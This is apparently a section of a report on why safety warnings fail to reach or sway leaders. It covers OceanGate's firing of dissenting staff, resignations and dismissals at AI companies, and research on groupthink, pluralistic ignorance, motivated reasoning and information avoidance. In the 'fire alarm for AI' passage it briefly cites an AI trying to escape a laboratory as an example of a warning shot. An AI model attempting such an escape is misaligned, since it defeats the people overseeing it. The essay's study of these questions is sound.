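The probability of a real problem when the leader hears nothing would fall below 2.5% only if the channel delivered at least 51% of real problems. With three levels of management, each would have to pass on just over 86% of the reports it receives. Removing two of the three levels instead would only lower the probability to 2.7%, while a direct line from the employee to the leader would lower it to 1.0%.

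Softening bad news can do as much damage as withholding it. If a tester puts the risk at 10% and each of three managers cuts the figure by 40%, the leader hears about 2.2%. Each manager may think they have only removed some exaggeration.

Real organisations do not know these probabilities, but they can estimate them. A leader could take 20 serious problems that engineers recorded last year and count how many reached the top before they caused trouble. If only four did, hearing no bad news this year is only weak evidence that nothing is seriously wrong.

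### OceanGate

OceanGate was an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 its submersible Titan imploded, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists the company's treatment of staff among the primary causes. OceanGate had fired senior employees, and the threat of being fired discouraged others from raising concerns.

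On 18 January 2018 the director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot, submitted an inspection report on Titan. It listed 26 items that he wanted OceanGate to fix before anyone used the vessel. In a two-hour meeting the next day, which Rush recorded, he argued for more tests of the hull. Rush said that the director's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. OceanGate fired the director four days later, in a letter that gave their disagreement about the hull as the reason.

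People outside the company also objected. In March 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. Their professional society did not formally send the letter, but Rush received a draft and phoned one of the people behind it to complain. In April 2019 an experienced submersible owner heard noises like gunshots during a test dive and told Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to gather data.

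That spring the director of engineering told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve an expedition to the Titanic. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. In May a pilot inspecting Titan found a large crack, and OceanGate eventually retired the hull. The company then fired the director of engineering. By his account, Rush told him that two board members wanted someone to take responsibility, and that it would not be Rush.

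In 2022, when OceanGate was using its second hull, a contractor complained about faulty navigation and passed on passengers' concerns about a loud bang during a dive. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. Sensor data from that season also pointed to serious structural damage. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the company did not review the data, misunderstood it or wilfully ignored it. The hull imploded in 2023.

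Rush heard most of these warnings and dismissed them, so a better reporting channel would not have fixed the main failure. But the firings also made later silence more likely, because each one removed someone able to recognise a dangerous hull and gave the remaining staff a reason to keep quiet. By 2023 OceanGate no longer had a director of engineering.

The 2019 refusal suggests that authority can protect people where advice fails. Rush wanted the director of engineering's approval for the expedition, and when he didn't get it, he ordered the extra dives during which the pilot found the crack. The director of marine operations, by contrast, had only been able to make recommendations.

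The Coast Guard investigators knew the submersible had imploded, so hindsight could have affected their view of the causes. Their strongest evidence avoids this problem because the inspection report, the recording of the meeting and the dismissal letter all date from 2018, before the implosion. But all three concern the first hull, so they do not show what Rush knew about the one that imploded.

### Warnings inside AI companies

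MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He wrote on the social media platform X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contributed to his decision.

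Coxon said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before he would have received any shares. The timing makes a financial motive less likely. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

The case is therefore weak evidence of upward silence, because Coxon did not reveal a danger that managers had hidden from the chief executive. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior staff already knew about the danger, so the disagreement seems to have been about what to do.

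In November there were signs of a wider gap between staff and leaders. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

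These sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. An executive who seems out of touch may never have heard the bad news, or may have heard it and reached a different conclusion. The internal debates suggest at least some of it reached executives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back a model even at a cost, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

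OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff on 1 October 2026 is the most disputed case. Two of the three, researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team who had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

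NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the accounts the three gave on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the reason given for her firing was opening an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and that the IT department had not removed her access when she asked.

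OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included keeping the ability to monitor AI models and continuing to work with outside evaluators.

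Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish careless handling of confidential information, even by an employee who has raised safety concerns. OceanGate's letter, by contrast, gave a dispute about safety as the reason for the firing.

But a dismissal can silence colleagues whatever the true reason for it. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leaders that the way the company had handled their departure was making staff "afraid to speak", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested their claim. The fear is plausible, though, because colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke cannot tell which conversations are safe.

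### The power of scarce researchers

Some AI researchers have far more power to object than most employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the best are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many criticise company strategy in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers.

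This pressure seems to have had results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation, and it has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's policies to what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing.

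More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. OpenAI employees had also e-mailed warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The theory that frightened staff stay silent does not fit these companies well. When leaders know about a concern and carry on, the problem is more likely to be that they dismissed it.

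This evidence has limits. A famous researcher with offers from rivals can annoy an executive at little risk, but a contractor or a junior tester may not be able to, and the junior tester may be the first to see a bad result. Public arguments about regulation are also easier to observe than a manager's decision to leave an awkward test result out of a summary. Employees who speak freely about the future of humanity may still be reluctant to say that their own team's safeguard does not work.

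### Do speak-up measures and legal protection work?

Companies often respond to silence by teaching employees to speak up. Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested such training in a randomised trial, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). Some practising anaesthesiologists attended a workshop on challenging colleagues, while a control group did not. Both groups then took part in a simulated operation in which others made questionable decisions. The workshop made no detectable difference to how they responded. A single session may be too little to overcome habits formed over a career.

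Changing the leader's behaviour may work better. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) describe a field experiment in which some leaders asked their teams for criticism and others told their teams about criticism they had received themselves. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt safer taking risks such as admitting mistakes. Asking for criticism had no lasting effect. The experiment did not test whether leaders made better decisions, and people who feel safe may still not report a danger.

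Some evidence suggests that internal hotlines help. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a large provider of reporting systems to American companies. Companies whose employees used these systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding gives directors a reason to worry when a hotline receives no calls.

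Employees who take their concerns outside the company often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. These rewards are hard to copy for AI safety, because a warning that prevents an accident usually produces no recovered money to share.

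Legal protection also depends on an agency that acts in time. After OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, he complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a law that protects seamen who report safety problems. OceanGate sued him. The investigator had a large backlog and never began the investigation, and an e-mail about the case never reached the right person at the Coast Guard. After ten months the director withdrew the complaint, citing the emotional toll. The US Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene before Titan's dangerous test dives.

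Employees of AI companies have asked for stronger whistleblower protection since at least June 2024, when current and former staff published an open letter. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

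The Californian law protects reports to state and federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who gives an evaluator too much information may have to rely on other laws or the company's own rules for protection.

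## Groupthink and conformity among those who decide

When a board or cabinet receives a warning, it can judge the danger less well than its members would have alone. The best-known explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group seeks agreement at the expense of appraising alternatives. Experiments better support two other explanations, which are that groups fail to pool what their members know and that people take each other's calm as a sign of safety.

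### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis asked how able, experienced advisers could agree on plans that failed badly. His leading example was the invasion of Cuba in April 1961. President Kennedy and his advisers approved a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he thought largely the same advisers had handled well.

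*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out his full theory as a causal chain before criticising it. The chain starts with seven conditions. The group must be cohesive, though cohesion alone is not enough. Four conditions concern the organisation: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, and its members share a background and ideology. The last two concern the situation. Members face a serious outside threat with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, and their self-esteem is low because of recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

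Under these conditions, Janis argued, members seek agreement to keep up their morale, which produces eight symptoms. He illustrated most of them from the Bay of Pigs:

- An illusion of invulnerability: the group believed it could keep the American role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak.
- Shared rationalisation of warnings: here Janis used the Vietnam War. When someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing did not bring North Vietnam to negotiate, the answer was that another four weeks would.
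- Unquestioned belief in the group's morality: Senator William Fulbright put his misgivings to the group, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.
- Stereotypes of opponents: the advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force.
- Pressure on dissenters: Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once. When he asked members for their votes, he did not call on his adviser Arthur Schlesinger, whom he knew to be a sceptic.
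- Self-censorship: Schlesinger had objected in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings.
- An illusion of unanimity: members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held very different assumptions about the plan.
- "Mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information: the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

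These symptoms are supposed to cause seven faults in the group's decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives. It does not re-examine its preferred choice when new risks appear, or reconsider options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours facts that support its choice and makes no contingency plans. Janis later insisted that groupthink can be identified only when practically all the symptoms are present, along with the conditions and the faults.

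### What the tests found

*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), describes an early laboratory test that Matie Flowers published in 1977. Flowers formed 40 teams of students, some of friends and others of strangers, and trained each team's leader either to invite discussion or to push a preferred solution. The teams played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many they shared. Teams with leaders who invited discussion mentioned more facts and proposed more solutions, but whether the members were friends made no difference.

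Later experiments mostly followed this pattern. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, teams whose leader stated a preference early tended to adopt it, though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other teams did. Leana also found more self-censorship in less cohesive teams, the opposite of Janis's prediction. Esser cites a pooled analysis of nine experiments that found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, but suggested that cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

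In 2000, Won-Woo Park made the most ambitious attempt to test the whole theory of groupthink, using 64 teams of four students. Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) reports that only two of Park's 23 predictions held and that seven relationships ran clearly in the opposite direction.

Historical evidence supports Janis somewhat more. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) took historians' accounts of ten decisions and used a standard set of statements to describe how each group had worked. They compared these descriptions with profiles of groupthink and of careful deliberation, and the results matched Janis's own verdict on all seven cases he had analysed. But when they tested his causal chain, only organisational faults, such as a biased leader and a lack of procedure, were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement. Cohesion and a threatening situation had weak links to it. The historians also knew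 how each decision had turned out, so hindsight may have affected their accounts of the meetings.

Aldag and Fuller object that researchers who study only fiascoes cannot learn what causes them, because successful groups may show the same symptoms. Case studies of the 1986 launch of the shuttle Challenger have this weakness. Aldag and Fuller add that the finding about directive leaders is partly true by definition, since a leader who discourages discussion of alternatives will hear fewer of them. They also note that no experiment had used real politicians, officers or managers. This criticism also limits the case against Janis, because we can learn little about a cabinet in a crisis from students who discuss an imaginary teacher for half an hour.

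The psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink Janis described are real but common. People censor themselves, press dissenters to conform and grow overconfident even in ordinary groups that face no crisis and have little cohesion. Baron proposed that the symptoms arise whenever people identify with the group, see what its norm is and doubt their own judgement. If he is right, finding these symptoms in the minutes of a disastrous meeting does little to explain the disaster, because the minutes of many harmless meetings would contain them too.

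These tests most strongly support the role of the leader, followed by the need for a methodical procedure. The tests do not support cohesion as a warning sign, so directors have little reason to worry just because an executive team gets on well. They have more reason to worry if the chief executive opens the discussion of a safety report by saying that the release should go ahead.

Even the Bay of Pigs may fit the theory of groupthink less well than Janis thought. Documents declassified since he wrote suggest that Kennedy judged the plan largely on political grounds, including the damage to his reputation if he cancelled it. He might have gone ahead even if every adviser had voiced their doubts.

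### Information that only some members hold

A group can miss a danger even when nobody suppresses information. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, they divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths and a rival looked better. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

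Members spend much of a discussion telling each other what they already know, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more of them know it. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, on how groups use information that not all members share. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had. When information was divided this way, groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than when everyone had all of it.

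In a developing crisis, a company can fail to stop when it should because each of its leaders holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three executives each put the chance of disaster at 1%, and each then learns of a different warning sign that doubles the odds. Each now estimates about 2%, which is below the 2.5% threshold in the earlier example, so all three sincerely vote to carry on. If the signs are independent and the executives share them, the odds rise eightfold and the estimate reaches about 7.5%, so they should halt.

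Researchers designed the tasks in these experiments to mislead, and in many real decisions everyone's share of the evidence points the same way. But a new kind of danger could easily produce a situation like the ones in the experiments. The head of security might know about one odd event and the head of research about another, and neither might see a reason to mention it.

### The smoke-filled room

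Groups can also fall into pluralistic ignorance, in which each member privately has doubts but takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in 1968 by asking students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). Of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

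If the students in groups of three had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who did not report it said afterwards they had thought it was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

*Bystander Apathy*, an essay on this research, describes another reason for inaction: diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes that somebody else will act first and bear the burden. A director who recognises the danger but leaves it to colleagues needs a clear duty to act, whereas one who has been falsely reassured by colleagues' calm needs to learn what they really think.

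The false reassurance can change a decision. Suppose five directors each read a safety report and privately put the risk at 4%. Each sees four calm colleagues, assumes the report reassured them, and lowers their own estimate to 2%. The board then votes unanimously to carry on, although each director's first estimate supported a halt.

Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled bystander experiments with more than 7,000 participants in total. They found that the presence of others discouraged people from helping, but less so when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Leaders are therefore probably most vulnerable to this effect early in a developing crisis, when the signs are still ambiguous.

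### A fire alarm for AI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. People leave when they hear the alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, and nobody will look foolish for leaving.

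Yudkowsky argued that no event would make concern about AGI respectable, because experts do not agree on any sign that it is close. Even inventors can be badly wrong about their own field. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Leaders who wait for concern to become respectable may therefore fail to act before the danger arrives.

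Events have partly supported this argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once expected to signal AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have done all of these without causing general alarm. The page distinguishes these milestones from a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger directly, such as an AI trying to escape from a laboratory.

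Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, disputes the claim that people need an alarm. Societies became cautious about nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and climate change without a single moment when worry became acceptable. Surveys, public statements and small incidents can make it a little easier to speak. Grace also suggests building alarms deliberately. For example, a company could announce in advance which test result would make it stop.

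Another objection is that doubts about AI are no longer private. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and many of their employees have since signed the July letter on pacing. People who openly say they are afraid, and carry on, are not being misled by each other's calm. Colleagues' calm can also be evidence that the danger is small, if they have looked into it and sincerely think so. Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible on narrower questions where executives may never have compared their private views, such as whether one odd test result justifies delaying a release.

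### Why denial can spread

In 2013 the economist Roland Bénabou published a model of collective denial that requires neither group cohesion nor fear of embarrassment. People in the model enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait to learn how a project will turn out. When bad news arrives, a person can accept it or explain it away. Denial preserves hope, but the person then keeps putting effort into a project that may not be worth it.

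Whether denial is tempting depends on what other people do. Let θ be the value of the project to each person if everyone carries on. A share α of the result depends on a person's own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on everyone else's. If a fraction e of the others carry on, a realist who has stopped working still expects to receive

(1 − α) × e × θ.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the project will do harm, with θ equal to −10. If everyone else accepts the news and stops, e is 0 and the realist expects no loss, but if they are in denial and carry on, the realist expects a loss of 8 and cannot prevent it. Other people's denial therefore makes the truth more painful to accept, and each new denier makes denial more tempting for the rest.

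The opposite happens when other people's denial benefits those around them. Suppose θ is 2 and the effort costs each person 3. A realist stops, because their own effort would bring them only 0.4. But if the others overrate the project and carry on, the realist still gains 1.6 from their work. This makes the truth easier to face, so denial by some people tends to make others less likely to join in.

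Bénabou concludes that denial spreads when it harms others and limits itself when it helps them. It also tends to spread from leaders to employees, because employees' futures depend more on what their leaders do than the other way round. An employee who thinks a product is dangerous but cannot stop it has a motive to avoid thinking about the danger.

Leaving weakens that motive if only the company is in danger, because someone who resigns and sells their shares has little left to dread. Leaving helps less if everyone is in danger. The model shows how a group of self-interested people could delude themselves into a disaster, but Bénabou did not measure how often this happens.

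### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that groupthink often undermined scientific advice to the government in the years before the pandemic. It also found that the advisers had too little freedom to express differing views and faced too little challenge from outside. The government had planned mainly for influenza and was poorly prepared for a different disease.

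The second report, from November 2025, covers decisions made during the pandemic and describes the response as "too little, too late". The Inquiry concluded that the seriousness of the threat should have been clear by the end of January 2020, and called February "a lost month". The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Modelling cited in the report suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

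The two reports do not show that groupthink, in Janis's sense, caused the delay. The first report found groupthink mainly in planning and advice before 2020. The second report describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government, in which the loudest voices prevailed. Such a culture is almost the opposite of the friendly, close-knit group in Janis's theory, though it could silence doubters just as effectively. The delay also had more ordinary causes, including a shortage of tests and poor data on how far the virus had spread.

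Some of the people involved had reason to favour groupthink as an explanation, since an official who blames the group takes less of the blame personally. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, used the word 15 times in evidence to Parliament, according to Aldag. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury replied that blaming groupthink obscured the real reasons for the bad decisions. The Inquiry's evidence is strongest on a narrower point, that a body of experts can settle on one kind of threat for years when nobody outside it has the job of asking about others.

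### Remedies

Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, divide the group into subgroups, invite outside experts and hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) points out that few researchers have tested these measures directly. The experiments on directive leaders do support the first measure, which a chief executive can easily follow by speaking last.

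Janis also wanted at least one member to act as devil's advocate, arguing against the majority whatever their own view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2001, comparing groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been assigned the role. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking and did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate tested. One experiment found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

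Nemeth's explanation is that listeners treat an assigned objection as a performance. They need not wonder why a sensible colleague disagrees, and they may come away feeling they have already considered the other side. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real disagreement at the start made groups less inclined to look only for supporting information, and it did so more effectively than a devil's advocate. A board that wants dissent should therefore appoint people who hold different views, or find out who already has doubts and ask them to speak.

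Collecting estimates in private can reveal those doubts. If the five directors in the earlier example had written down their estimates before the discussion, they would have seen that all five were 4%, rather than seeing only each other's calm faces. The chair can also bring out information that only one member holds by announcing who is responsible for knowing what. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more of this information when everyone knew who the experts were.

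Holding members accountable for the decision may also help, though the evidence is mixed. Marceline Kroon and colleagues (1991) told some groups that they would be held accountable, and these groups made better and less risky decisions than the others. Esser reports that a second experiment found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. Kroon and colleagues expected accountability to work when a group fears failure, but not when it is excited by an opportunity. An AI company about to release its best model may be excited in this way.

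The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders who challenge official plans. A red team can bring in real disagreement, but the leader has to respond to it. Kennedy gave Senator Fulbright, a sincere outside critic, time to speak, but the meeting then moved on to the next item.

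## Motivated reasoning and the avoidance of unwelcome information

A leader can hear a sincere objection in full, as Kennedy heard Senator Fulbright's, and still not change course. The leader may honestly disagree, or may find reasons to dismiss the danger because admitting it would have consequences the leader wants to avoid. The second response is motivated reasoning, which is steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one.

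Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they fail they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. But the goal affects which facts they remember and which rules they use to judge those facts. Students who want to believe they will do well, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different goal would have brought different facts to mind.

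A chief executive who calls a dangerous system safe is lying if they know it is dangerous, but motivated reasoning can lead them to believe it is safe. Wishful thinking is a looser term for believing something because it is pleasant, whether or not one tries to justify it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, even if the belief is unwelcome. For example, an engineer who expects a system to fail may ignore its good results, even though they would be glad to be wrong.

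### Asking more of unwelcome evidence

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated one way this works. They told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put saliva on a test strip and wait, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. This was bad news for participants who believed a change would mean they were healthy, and good news for those who believed it would mean they had the deficiency.

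Participants who received bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, and more of them tested themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have distorted the result.

An AI company could do the same without breaking any rule. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous system 80% of the time and never fails a safe one. The team accepts a pass immediately, but when a system fails, it checks the equipment and repeats the test, up to three runs in total. Rechecking a surprising failure is sensible, but rechecking only failures gives a dangerous system more chances to pass. If the runs are independent, the probability that it passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single run.

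### Bargainers and bankers

In other experiments, participants had something to lose by deceiving themselves. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident, with one student suing the other for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence that a judge had read, and guessed how much the judge had awarded. Accurate guesses earned a reward. Each side also paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and these fees lowered their course grades. In the ordinary version of the exercise, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle within half an hour.

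Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of evidence. In one experiment they review, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their sides from the start. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe self-serving judgements in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Outside the laboratory, though, negotiators may make one-sided claims as a tactic without believing them.

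The American housing boom of the 2000s provides evidence from people with far more at stake. Many people later assumed that the bank staff who packaged mortgages into securities had seen the crash coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked what these staff did with their own homes, since nobody has a professional reason to overpay for a house. They traced the property records of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

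Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, the managers studied increased their exposure, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their property investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. Most of these managers therefore seem to have believed in the boom.

It is harder to show that the managers believed in the housing market because they wanted to. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in the business, and Cheng and colleagues accept that a rational person with the same information might also have missed the bubble. The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, and the managers' own homes are weak evidence of what they thought of mortgages to risky borrowers.

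Top bank executives may have known more. Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, found that banks tended to do worse in the crisis when their five most senior executives had sold more of their own shares before house prices peaked in mid-2006. Among banks with more exposure to the housing bubble, each standard deviation of extra selling was associated with a further 13.33 percentage point drop in returns. Share sales by independent directors and other officers had no significant link to later performance.

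Executives at riskier banks sold their shares but did not reduce their banks' exposure to property. Akin and colleagues conclude that these executives knew their banks were taking excessive risks. If so, motivated reasoning may explain the managers' conduct, but self-interest better explains that of the executives.

### Choosing not to know

Leaders can also protect a comfortable belief through information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something free and useful because it might be unwelcome. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The larger payment might leave a stranger better or worse off, and participants could find out which by clicking a button. Many took the $6 without clicking the button.

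*Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When participants could choose whether to see the information, about 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers provided it. Some people therefore seem to use ignorance as an excuse for choices they would be ashamed to make knowingly.

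The same temptation can arise with the stopping rule. In the earlier example, a halt costs $50 million and the harm would cost $2 billion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden flaw. If it does, the chance of harm is 10%, and otherwise it is zero. The overall risk is 2%, below the 2.5% stopping threshold, so the chief executive can carry on with an expected loss of $40 million.

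A free and perfectly reliable test would show whether the flaw exists. With the test, the company would halt only in the 20% of cases where there is a flaw, at an expected cost of $10 million. Running the test is clearly better than not running it. But a chief executive who dreads a halt may refuse the test, and can then sincerely say that the best available estimate is below the threshold.

A leader can have good reasons to decline a test that takes months or raises many false alarms. Refusal is more suspicious when the test takes little time and money and the same company readily pays for tests of how well its product performs.

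### Escalation of commitment

A leader who chose a project has a further motive to believe in it. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. Money already spent should not affect the threshold for stopping, since stopping cannot recover it. A chief executive who has spent $900 million on a dangerous system should apply the same threshold as a successor who inherits it, but only the first would have to admit wasting the money.

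Barry Staw, one of the psychologists behind the theory of threat rigidity, tested this in 1976 with 240 business students. Each student played an executive who had to divide $20 million between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen to fund one part, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it an average of about $13 million. Students in the other conditions gave around $9 million.

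Most attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have not fully reproduced its result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising option. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists another replication with mixed results.

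Responsibility for a project is also only one possible reason to persist with it. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared the many causes that researchers had proposed over 35 years. A manager may carry on because the project is nearly finished, or because they have good reason to expect a recovery. Persistence by the person who started a project is therefore weak evidence of impaired judgement unless someone with the same information but no stake in the project would have stopped.

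### When honest people disagree

Two honest people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s argued that all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation. They said people might draw self-serving conclusions because these seemed more plausible given their existing beliefs.

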